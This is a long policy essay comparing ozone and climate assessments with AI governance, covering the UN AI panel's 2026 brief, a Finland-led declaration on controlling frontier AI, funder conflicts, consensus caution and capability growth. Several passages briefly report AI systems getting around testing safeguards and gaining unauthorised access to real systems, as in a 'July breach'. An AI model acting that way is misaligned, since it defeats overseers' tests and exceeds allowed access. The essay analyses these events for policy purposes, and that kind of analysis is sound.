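Secretary-General António Guterres strongly supported the brief the day it came out. He encouraged outside experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

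He also welcomed a declaration that the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched that day. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, including two from Finland and the president of the European Commission. They represent 20 countries and the Commission, although news reports described the declaration as coming from 22 countries. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

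The signatories said that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability.

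The declaration does not cite the panel. It came out on the same day as the brief, so negotiators had probably worked out most of it beforehand, using what OpenAI, METR and the press had already published. They may have seen a draft of the brief, but there is no good reason to credit the panel with the declaration. The breach prompted both texts, which raises the question of whether governments learn more from incidents than from reports.

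The United States and China did not sign the declaration, even though it did not demand slowing AI development. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, a South Korean report based on Politico's coverage, is mainly about their absence. President Stubb of Finland told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN system, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN.

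US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at the General Assembly, "We will not do that," referring to AI companies' request to be relieved of liability for harm, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. He took no position on the panel's findings. The Russian regional news site 72news.ru reports in *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ* that Xi Jinping had called for people to keep control of AI. This is close to the declaration's main demand, but China did not join the declaration.

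Four days later, after Trump and Xi met at the White House, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel implies that both governments consider such incidents worth discussing. But they could agree to it without endorsing the panel's explanation of the July breach, and diplomats had presumably prepared the summit before the brief appeared.

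### The dispute over funders

On 25 September the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation titled *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. In it, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Guterres had earlier presented the members as independent of any government, company or institution.

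In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not published the amounts, any conditions or declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this weakness was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

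The gap exists partly because the resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not say that the UN must publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a member with a relevant interest stayed out of a discussion. The resolution does require donors' voluntary contributions to be made public.

The September brief faulted the security around OpenAI's test and questioned how companies train agents, which suggests that the panel was not protecting its donors' investments. But a donor might also want more attention to extreme risks and less to everyday harms, and nothing in the brief rules out that kind of influence. Publishing the declarations of interest would help address both concerns. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only after the glacier error had damaged its credibility.

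Tucker and colleagues had also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do with IPCC summaries. According to the September press release, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

### Two AI assessments with one chair

The two assessments that Bengio leads have different mandates but some of the same subjects.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
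|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement at the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Governments' role | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Shorter reports | Key updates | Thematic briefs |
| United States in 2026 | Commented on drafts but declined to sign | Voted against the members |
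| China in 2026 | Nominated an expert | Voted for the members |

Bengio and colleagues had left the wider social effects of AI to other work, including the UN panel's. The panel's July report covered those effects, but its first brief dealt with loss of control, which the AI report also covers. The July report also repeated the AI report's argument about the evidence dilemma.

This affects how much an official should learn from the second report. In the invented dispute over the inland sea, a joint panel's finding raised the minister's confidence from 50% to about 82%. The same finding from a second, equally reliable and fully independent panel would raise it to about 95%. If the second panel only repeated the first one's work, his confidence would stay at 82%. The UN panel falls between these two cases. It has a different co-chair, and the Assembly appointed its members, but it shares a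 leading scientist with the AI report and draws on much of the same research.

The overlap probably made the panel faster, since Bengio's other team had been reviewing evidence on loss of control for more than two years. It also gives a government that distrusts Bengio a reason to distrust both bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists him as co-president of LawZero, a research organisation devoted to safer systems, so he also has an interest in how people regard the risks of AI.

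### What the panel gave up for speed

Outsiders reviewed the drafts of the 2026 AI report in two rounds. The UN panel published its brief 26 days after the investigators' reports. Its press release does not mention any outside review, and Guterres invited experts after the brief was out.

The panel called the text an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for documents that have not been through its formal editing. The label is little guide to the quality of the science. The lack of a known review procedure is more serious. If an expert finds an error, the panel can correct it in a later version, but the leaders who read the first version in New York may not notice the correction.

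The brief is also much narrower than the July report. Most countries do not develop advanced AI agents, and many of their immediate concerns are about other things, such as schools and access to computing power. A panel that responds to events will tend to write about dramatic events with a date and a known cause. The mental health harms in the July report build up over many separate conversations, so they are less likely to prompt a brief even if they affect more people.

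## Whether consensus makes reports too cautious or too late

Some scholars think large joint assessments usually understate danger, whereas a brief about one dramatic event may overstate it. In their view, scientists who must agree on a text tend to choose the less alarming conclusions the evidence allows. The scientists may also take so long that the danger has changed by the time they publish.

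### The least-drama hypothesis

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012), in *Climate change prediction*, called this tendency toward caution "erring on the side of least drama". They began by comparing old forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC expected the sea to rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. In the summer of 2007 Arctic sea ice shrank well below the IPCC's worst-case projection. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

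They say this is because scientists value restraint and lose more standing by raising a false alarm than by missing a real danger. The usual statistical tests have the same bias, since researchers using them need strong evidence to claim an effect, even if that means missing some real effects.

In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warm, so the clouds needed for large ozone losses did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". The warning had been reasonable. In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic lost about as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years.

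Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often more severe than the figures in IPCC reports. This suggests the reports may be too cautious, but he was describing other people's private views.

The record of forecasts is also more mixed than the hypothesis implies. In its first report, the IPCC predicted more warming than followed, and the temperature projections in its next three reports were about right. The 2007 report's statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of ten specialists who reviewed the question in 2010, and its claim about Himalayan glaciers was a gross exaggeration. Several of the comparisons that Brysse and her co-authors cite share much of the same data. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting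 evidence* quotes the climate researcher Alexis Berg, who says scientists' projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

If scientists do understate danger, joint writing may not be the reason. Brysse and colleagues point out that many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. Those geologists were not writing an assessment, and no industry was pressing them. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups understate danger more than individuals do, but they say this needs more study. Blaming consensus would require a case in which individual scientists expected something worse than the group was willing to write.

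### Ozone models without the decisive reactions

The ozone forecasts of the early 1980s are a well-documented failure, but they are not such a case. In the 1985 joint assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues reviewed a decade of forecasts (*Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*). Since 1974, modellers had predicted ozone losses ranging from 3–5% to 15–20%. The predictions changed mostly because laboratory measurements improved and modellers added reactions they had overlooked. For constant CFC emissions, the estimated loss was 5 to 9% in the 1981 joint assessment, 2 to 4% in a 1984 American national assessment, and again between 5 and 9% in the 1985 joint assessment. The predicted effect of exhaust from high-flying aircraft changed from an ozone loss to a gain in 1977, and back to a loss in 1980.

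The chapter expressed the hope that "omission of critical steps is now less likely", but the forecasts still lacked a critical step that was described a few dozen pages later. The stratosphere stores much of its chlorine in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. As gases, the two hardly react with each other, but on the walls of laboratory equipment they react quickly and release chlorine. Johnston and colleagues thought this might also happen on droplets of sulfuric acid in the stratosphere. They left it out of the forecasts because nobody had measured it well enough. Such reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds were already leading to ozone loss over Antarctica.

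The estimates of uncertainty could not reveal that a reaction was missing from the model, because they came from varying the rates of the reactions already in it. Richard Stolarski, who had helped propose the chlorine chain reaction, and his colleague Douglass ran a model 329 times, each time picking the reaction rates at random from within their margins of error. For emissions at about the rate at the time, the average ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. They then discarded every run that did not match measurements of three gases at an altitude of 25 km. The remaining 125 runs gave an average loss of 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The measurements had made the forecast both lower and apparently more certain, even though the model was still incomplete.

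Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster use the term "negative learning" for cases in which new information moves scientists away from the right answer. Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) warned in *Learning about ozone depletion* that such learning can mislead policymakers, particularly when scientists rely on few observations and a simplified model of a complex system.

In a simulation of climate policy, more data fail to correct a model with a missing part. A planner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as temperature records come in, but her model lacks a feedback that adds to the warming once the planet is 1°C warmer than before industrialisation. When the planet warms more than she expected, she concludes that it is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Because this explanation is wrong, her forecasts for a century ahead are still too low, and those she makes in 2080 are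 worse than those she made in 2000. She therefore cuts emissions too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. When the missing feedback reduces warming instead, more data again fail to correct her model, but the expected cost is only $10 billion. Both amounts depend heavily on the economic assumptions.

Consensus was not the main reason that forecasts of ozone loss were too low, since the American assessment of 1984 gave a lower forecast than either joint assessment. Modellers working alone missed the same chemistry, and the joint report at least mentioned the gap. The low forecasts still did harm by helping to persuade manufacturers to stop looking for substitutes. Watson told Grundmann that tests for long-term toxicity take several years, so companies could not quickly make up the lost time.

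### The ice missing from the 2007 range

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m by 2100. This range included the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers and the surface of the ice sheets. The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at recent rates. But parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet had recently been changing much faster than the models predicted. If the whole sheet disintegrated, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 m over centuries or millennia.

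By Brysse and colleagues' account, the authors had at least four options:

1. Use the existing ice models and warn readers about their faults.
2. Give several simpler estimates and discuss how credible each was.
3. Present the range as a probable lower bound.
4. Leave out future changes in ice flow and say so.

They chose the last option. The simpler estimates were only beginning to appear and had not yet passed peer review. Several authors later said that they had made the best judgment they could with the information they had. Soon after the report, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 m. The authors themselves decided what to leave out, although it is often government delegates who weaken summaries.

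Declining to invent a number was defensible, but the third option would have warned readers that 0.59 m was not an upper limit, without requiring new evidence. Jessica O'Reilly, who interviewed ice-sheet scientists for the least-drama paper, discusses the omission in a chapter on uncertainty in Part IV of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC (2022). She points out that engineers would build very different levees for a middling rise in sea level than for a high one. The 2007 range gave them no reliable figure for a high rise.

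The omission from the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range is better evidence against consensus than the ozone models are, because some scientists were willing to estimate what the group left out. But the IPCC's deadline and its preference for peer-reviewed work may explain the omission just as well as a fear of seeming dramatic does. No one yet knows whether the range will prove too low for 2100, but the report still failed to inform governments of a serious possibility.

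### Agreement that hides dissent

Consensus also has critics who think it makes scientists sound too sure. Mike Hulme, a geographer who studies the IPCC, has written about the limits of seeking consensus and traces the practice to remarks by John Houghton in 1990. Reiner Grundmann, who interviewed Watson, thinks it goes back further, to the ozone assessments. O'Reilly objects that the IPCC's standard terms for uncertainty give its findings "a veneer of completeness and authority". The terms also sideline research that does not fit them, such as some social science and Indigenous knowledge.

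Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* adds the political objection that if scientists play down their doubts to avoid helping opponents of regulation, they give up an argument for precaution. Uncertainty about how dangerous the warming will be is itself a reason to cut emissions, just as people insure a house without knowing whether it will burn. According to the essay, some campaigners now treat talk of uncertainty as a form of denial.

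A report can be both too cautious and too confident. The IPCC's 2007 report based its range for sea-level rise on the parts its authors could calculate and agree on, so the range was lower and narrower than the range of views scientists held.

Watson's rule that an assessment should include every serious view would have helped in 2007, when the authors could have published a second range based on the simpler estimates. It would have helped much less in 1985, because the modellers lacked the measurements to make a competing forecast that included surface reactions.

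Printing minority views also means deciding which ones deserve space. Watson complained in 1995 that even some good scientists claimed CFCs were too heavy to reach the stratosphere, although instruments had already found the chlorine there. An editor who gave that claim equal space would have misinformed ministers. A reasonable rule would be to print a minority view if its supporters can explain the existing measurements, and to say what new evidence would resolve the disagreement.

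### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly, so governments have to weigh the risk of acting too early against the risk of waiting too long. A government that acts too early may find an ineffective measure hard to remove.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million in harm if a suspected danger is real, but officials think there is only a 10% chance that it is. They can pay for the safeguard now or wait a year for a report that will settle the question.

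| Choice | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Never act | $200 million | 0 | $20 million |
| Wait, with 20% of the harm occurring first | $50 million | 0 | $5 million |
| Wait, with 60% of the harm occurring first | $130 million | 0 | $13 million |

Waiting will probably save the officials the cost of an unnecessary safeguard, so they should wait if most of the harm would come later. They should still act now if the danger develops quickly.

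The table assumes the report is always right. Suppose instead that its authors are so cautious that they miss a real danger half the time. Even if only 20% of the harm comes during the first year, the expected cost of waiting rises from $5 million to $12.5 million, which is more than the cost of acting now. A government should therefore be less willing to wait for a report if it thinks the authors tend to understate danger.

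Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. But they can apply this principle only to dangers they know about, so an omission like the one in 2007 matters even to a government willing to act early.

### The arithmetic of delay

One way researchers measure AI agents' abilities is by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier, which implies that the length doubled every seven and a half months or faster. In their key update of October 2025, they had reported that systems succeeded half the time at tasks of more than two hours, up from 18 minutes, which implies a doubling about every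 four and a half months or faster.

The difference shows how uncertain these rates are. They depend on how often a system must succeed, and each comes from only two points in time. They also describe mostly software work, and the same systems may still fail to count the objects in a picture. A system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

The next table shows how much a quantity grows at two constant rates. One is slightly faster than the October figures imply, and the other equals the slower estimate.

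| Time since the last report | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| 5 years | about 33,000 times | 256 times |
| 7 years | about 2.1 million times | about 2,400 times |

Many IPCC cycles last about five to seven years. If tasks start at half an hour, five years of growth would lead to tasks of about three working weeks at the slower rate and about eight working years at the faster one. Neither is a forecast, because progress may slow down or speed up. But an official with only a five-year-old report could not tell which of these had happened.

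The atmosphere changes much more slowly. When Johnston and Kaufman's group wrote, methane was increasing by about 1% a year, so a figure would have been only about 7% too low after seven years. Even CFC emissions growing by 3% a year would have risen by 23% over the same period. The IPCC's schedule may delay new findings about climate, but the gas figures in its reports stay usable until the next edition.

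The evidence in the annual AI report is also older than the report's date suggests. Just before the second edition came out, the evidence in the first was about 14 months old. A quantity that doubles every four months grows about elevenfold in 14 months.

### Which remedies help

Interim updates reduce delay the most. By the October 2025 update, the evidence in the first edition was a little over ten months old. In that time, the same quantity would have grown about sixfold instead of elevenfold. Even shorter gaps are possible, as the UN panel's September brief showed, but they leave less time for review.

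An update could also have corrected the IPCC's sea-level range. Some of the research that missed the deadline for the 2007 report had been published by 2008, but the IPCC did not publish its next full report on the physical science until 2013.

Stated confidence levels help ministers tell a firm finding from a tentative one. Under guidance from 2010, IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they also use a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". But authors can only rate what they include, and the 2007 authors already had such scales when they left out changes in ice flow. The 2010 guidance therefore also instructs authors to describe unlikely outcomes that matter for decisions.

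The scales have also given governments something new to argue about. At the approval session in 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "dominant" because it was not one of the IPCC's calibrated terms. German delegates replied several times that a statement of fact didn't need a calibrated term. O'Reilly thinks the Saudi delegation used such demands for precision partly to slow the meeting.

Structured expert elicitation is a formal survey in which researchers ask specialists for their own estimates and combine the answers. The specialists do not have to agree on a text, so readers can see how far their views differ. The IPCC's rules allow such surveys, and the 2026 AI report includes forecasts that draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2007 a survey could have produced a rough upper estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise before a reliable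 model was available.

It would probably not have corrected the ozone forecasts, because most of the experts would have relied on the same incomplete chemistry. A better safeguard is to list the processes a model leaves out, say whether each would make the danger larger or smaller, and pay for the measurements needed to check. Johnston and Kaufman's group listed such processes and called for laboratory experiments on surface reactions. But their forecasts didn't indicate how much more ozone the world might lose if the missing reactions mattered.

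## How fast each series moved, and how much of the change the reports caused

On ozone and AI, rival states agreed in a common official text that the danger was real before the first full joint assessment came out. The table dates four events for each danger, with the time since the expert warning in brackets.

| Event | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent expert warning | June 1974 | 1979 | May 2023 |
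| Common official text by rival states | March 1985 (11 years) | May 1992 (13 years) | November 2023 (5 months) |
| Full joint assessment | Early 1986 (12 years) | August 1990 (11 years) | January 2025 (20 months) |
| Binding limit | September 1987 (13 years) | December 1997 (18 years) | None by December 2026 |

The ozone warning is Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs, and the climate warning is the American report that estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

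Among the common texts, the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the UN climate convention of 1992 are treaties, while the Bletchley Declaration is only a statement. But the Vienna Convention committed governments only to cooperate on research and similar matters. In the climate convention, developed countries agreed to aim at bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels but did not accept a binding limit.

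If a statement counts as a common text for AI, it should count for climate too. In December 1988, 20 months before the IPCC published its first report, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that called climate change a "common concern of mankind". If statements count, governments agreed on a text before the first full assessment in all three cases. If only treaties count, AI has no common text yet, and climate is the only case in which the assessment came first.

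The binding limits differ even more. The Montreal Protocol covered all the large producers of CFCs. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted limits meant to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The protocol took effect only in February 2005, 26 years after the warning of 1979, and did not limit the emissions of the two largest emitters at the time. China had no limit because it was a developing country, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The European Union has passed a binding law on AI, but the United States and China have accepted no common limit.

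### Dating the warning earlier

An earlier starting date makes little difference for ozone. *Synthesis of the Reports* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999), the ozone panels' review of their first decade, describes research in the early 1970s on whether exhaust from supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer. Counting from then would add about three years. For climate, counting from the American advisory report of 1965 would add 14 years, bringing the time governments took to reach the convention to 27 years.

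For AI, the measured speed depends on the starting date. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might give a machine a purpose they did not really want and then be unable to stop it in time. Bletchley came 63 years after that warning, so starting there makes AI the slowest case instead of the fastest. In January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter asking for work on making AI safe and beneficial. If the count starts with that letter, the interval is nearly nine years, close to the figure for ozone.

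A fair rule might be to start the count when experts warn about something that people are already making in growing amounts. CFCs met this test in 1974, and fossil fuels met it long before 1979. AI did not meet it in 1960, because nobody was building machines like those Wiener had in mind. For general-purpose AI, the best starting date under this rule is probably close to 2023, though arguably it is 2020, when companies were already training very large language models.

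The time from the common text to the binding limit does not depend on the warning. For ozone it was 30 months. For climate it was five and a half years from the convention, or nine years from the General Assembly's resolution. AI passed 30 months without a binding limit in May 2026. If there is still no limit, it will pass the climate interval in mid-2029 or, counting from the resolution, in late 2032. Governments recognised the danger from AI very quickly, but they have already taken longer than the ozone negotiators to agree a binding limit.

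Governments probably started quickly on AI partly because the heads of leading AI companies signed the warning about their own product instead of disputing it for years, as CFC makers had done. Governments also gave up very little by accepting the Bletchley text.

### What the reports added to the first texts

*Atmospheric Ozone 1985* cannot have persuaded governments to adopt the Vienna Convention, because its volumes appeared afterwards. NOAA's chronology lists both under 1985, but Benedick dates the report's publication to 1986. Joint science may still have helped. The smaller WMO report of 1981 was already available, and scientists had started work on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* in 1984, so their governments could ask them what they were finding.

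Albritton and Kuijpers write that the Vienna Convention signified a belief that ozone depletion was a real issue, a commitment to address it and an agreed way of doing so. Governments had accepted this on the basis of a forecast. The joint report then gave them numbers to use in negotiations, and the later panels had a stronger effect. In 1990 the parties chose nearly the same phase-outs that the panels had shown were needed to close the Antarctic ozone hole.

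For climate, the wording of the official texts is good evidence of the IPCC's influence. In 1988 the General Assembly noted that growing concentrations of greenhouse gases "could produce global warming". In 1990 the IPCC's scientists wrote that they were certain these increases would result "on average in an additional warming of the Earth's surface". The preamble to the 1992 convention contains the same phrase, which negotiators plainly took from the IPCC, and uses "will" where the 1988 text had "could". The report changed what rival governments were willing to state as fact, though it did not put climate on their agenda.

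Earlier, smaller assessments had helped draw political attention to climate change. Franz traced how the conclusions of the 1985 Villach conference spread. The World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, based the climate section of its 1987 report almost entirely on Villach. Several observers credit Gordon Goodman, who had taken part in Villach and advised the commission, with drafting that section. The commission then presented its report to the UN General Assembly, where a speech by the representative of the Maldives drew more attention to climate change. In the United States, Department of Energy officials gave Villach extra publicity by complaining loudly about it.

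Governments and campaigners took the idea of a target with a date from the scientists' workshops, but not the number. At workshops in 1987, some of the Villach group calculated that keeping warming to 0.1°C per decade could require carbon dioxide cuts of up to 66%. A large conference of officials, scientists and campaigners in Toronto in June 1988 called for a cut of about 20% by 2005. Franz heard several explanations for this figure. Some people credited environmental groups, while others said the energy working group had added 10% from greater efficiency to 10% from cleaner sources. It may also have been a compromise between the scientists' figure and doing almost nothing.

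The AI report has had no comparable effect on an official text. The IPCC's report came between the General Assembly's climate resolution and the convention, so the two texts can be compared word for word. On AI, the governments that met at Bletchley have not since agreed on a more definite statement that includes both the United States and China.

### The Antarctic hole and the flights of 1987

Joseph Farman and his British colleagues published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, so their paper cannot explain the convention. It could have influenced the Montreal negotiations, which began the following year.

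The Antarctic ozone hole was an unwelcome surprise to everyone who had relied on models. Benedick says the British group hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had not alerted anyone because their computers rejected readings far below what the models predicted. Chlorine over Antarctica had reached three times its natural level before ozone began to collapse each spring. Benedick also claims that the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic work for political reasons, and that American chemical manufacturers paid for it instead because they wanted the question settled.

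Watson told Grundmann that the ozone hole was "irrelevant on paper" to the American position but, as a "very personal deduction", that it was very important for the Europeans. He kept it out of the American case because, if governments had used the hole to justify the treaty and it had then turned out to be natural, opponents could have discredited the treaty too. He believed the forecast of worldwide ozone loss was reason enough for a treaty. His view of the Europeans is plausible, since he had shown some of their politicians the satellite pictures himself, but it is still one American's guess about their motives.

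In 1987 scientists still had three main explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone, winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below, or strong solar activity might have produced nitrogen compounds that attacked the ozone. An expedition to McMurdo Station in 1986 had found evidence for the chlorine explanation, but it was not conclusive.

In August and September 1987 American and European scientists flew instruments into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. They used a DC-8 airliner and a converted U-2 spy plane that could reach the affected layer. In late August they found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, while most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September the ozone had fallen sharply, and it was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest. The timing and the close match in location fitted the chlorine explanation and left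 little room for the others. Watson said that 99.9% of scientists now had no doubt.

Benedick dates the announcement of the flights' first results to about two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so the flights cannot have caused the Protocol. But they can help to explain why governments went much further in 1990. Without them, the Ozone Trends Panel could not have attributed the hole so firmly to man-made chlorine in March 1988, and DuPont reversed its position days after the panel reported. It makes little sense to ask whether the measurements or the assessment mattered more for this later step. The flights established the cause of the hole, and the panel checked that result against the other records and told governments and companies what it implied.

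### Substitutes, producers and the price of acting

Industry already had substitutes for only some uses of CFCs, although their availability is a common explanation for the ozone treaty's success. Albritton and Kuijpers write that more than half of CFC production had gone into low-value products such as spray cans and toys, for which alternatives existed but manufacturers had little reason to seek them. They write that substitutes for other uses were lacking in 1985, and testing new chemicals for toxicity would be expensive.

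Many substitutes for CFCs came after the treaty. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T and a small Florida firm announced a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards. Benedick concludes that the treaty created the market by making it certain that demand for CFCs would decline. Industry's expectations also mattered before the treaty. In September 1986, three months before the negotiations began, an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls.

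The small number of producers may be another reason. It makes a limit easier to negotiate and enforce, but it also helps producers organise against one. The European Community's early position relied largely on data and arguments from a few companies, including Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Today only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and governments have not agreed on a limit for those systems.

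The American government also had strong economic reasons to act. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, describe how close it came to changing its mind. In early 1987 Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments reopened the question of whether the science justified cutting CFCs. In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States and bring benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, which also seemed worth the cost.

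President Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers, but on 24 June he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive gives possible reasons for his decision besides the economic study. Secretary of State George Shultz had intervened, and without a treaty American courts might have forced the EPA to restrict CFCs at home, leaving foreign competitors free to keep making them.

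The economists needed a forecast of ozone loss to calculate the number of deaths, so the decision depended on science. It did not necessarily depend on the joint reports, because the EPA had made its own forecasts and American officials trusted American models. The joint reports were probably more useful to governments that did not trust those models.

The same calculation gave the opposite answer for climate. In 2007 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, while the Kyoto Protocol would bring it $12 billion in benefits at a cost of $325 billion. The climate figures are open to dispute, since they depend on how one values damage to other countries and to later generations. But the estimates help explain why governments acted faster on ozone, even though they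 had less evidence of actual damage in 1987 than the Kyoto negotiators had in 1997.

The economist Thomas Schelling had expected this before any of the full joint assessments existed. In a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, he judged the chance "negligible" that the Soviet Union, China and the United States would agree on a fair and lasting programme to restrict fossil fuels (quoted in Franz). Kyoto put no limit on China, and the United States stayed out. Russia's limit was equal to its 1990 emissions, but its emissions had since fallen far below that level as its industry collapsed.

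Agreement is also easier when rivals can check the measurements themselves, and governments have fewer such measurements for AI than for ozone or climate. The table lists these conditions alongside the results.

| Condition | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1997 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies make most of the product | Yes | No | Yes, for the most advanced systems |
| Official US estimate that a limit is worth far more than it costs | Yes | No | No |
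| Rivals can measure the danger themselves | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Alarming event in the preceding years | Antarctic hole | Heat wave of 1988 | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Binding limit on the main rivals | Yes | No | No |

Three cases are too few to isolate one cause among at least four candidates. But a small number of producers, shared measurements and an alarming event are each evidently not enough. Only the American estimate of costs and benefits varies with the outcome across the cases. A joint assessment can improve such estimates by making the forecast of harm more reliable, but it cannot make fossil fuels as easy to replace as the gases in spray cans.

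### What comparative studies found

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, gave experts more credit. He studied what he called epistemic communities, networks of professionals who share a view of what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. In a 1992 article on CFCs, he argued that such a network linked scientists with officials in the EPA, the State Department and UNEP, and shaped American policy and then the treaty. In earlier work on Mediterranean pollution, he found that governments took stronger measures where ecologists had gained influence in the ministries.

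On this theory, the same report should have more effect in a country where members of the network hold office. The ozone record fits, since the US government had many such officials and moved early, while the British and French governments had fewer and moved late. But British and French chemical companies were also behind in the search for substitutes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expert influence from that of commercial interest.

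Karen Litfin replied in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* that the science of 1987 was too uncertain to point to any one policy. Officials and other intermediaries decided how to present it, and both sides could use the same findings. She also thought the Antarctic hole made negotiators more willing to take precautions, even though they had agreed to leave it out of their formal reasoning. Watson's phrase "irrelevant on paper" suggests something similar. Franz cites Litfin and Edward Parson as finding that scientific consensus is a poorer guide to when states cooperate than many scholars assume.

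The most ambitious comparison came from the Social Learning Group, an international team that included William Clark and Jill Jäger. They followed ozone depletion, climate change and acid rain from 1957 to 1992 in nine countries, the European Community and international bodies. In their media data, attention to climate rose steeply in 1987 and 1988 and peaked in 1990. The IPCC's first report came out in August of that year, too late to have caused the rise.

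Their German case, as Franz summarises it, shows how a finding can reach a government through individuals. The climatologist Egon Degens attended the Villach conference in October 1985 and then joined discussions at the German Physical Society. The society soon warned of a climate catastrophe, and press reports in early 1986 showed Cologne Cathedral flooded by the North Sea. A parliamentary commission published its first recommendations in 1988. This pattern fits Haas's account, but the society had been studying climate since the early 1980s and might have issued its warning without Villach.

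Franz herself thinks the assessments may have been an intermediate step rather than an original cause. The Vienna Convention had just shown that a global environmental agreement was possible, which led some of the scientists at Villach to take a bolder line and made governments more open to a climate treaty. A researcher who saw only the bold report and the later treaty could easily give the report too much credit. The heat of June 1988, when the organisers in Toronto had to open extra press rooms, also helped the scientists.

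### AI after the reports and after the incidents

The statements that followed the AI reports were cautious and mostly came from single governments. Ministers wrote forewords, the Paris summit left out the 2025 report's main findings, and the United States kept its name off the 2026 edition. The incidents of summer 2026 led to a joint US–China text within 11 weeks.

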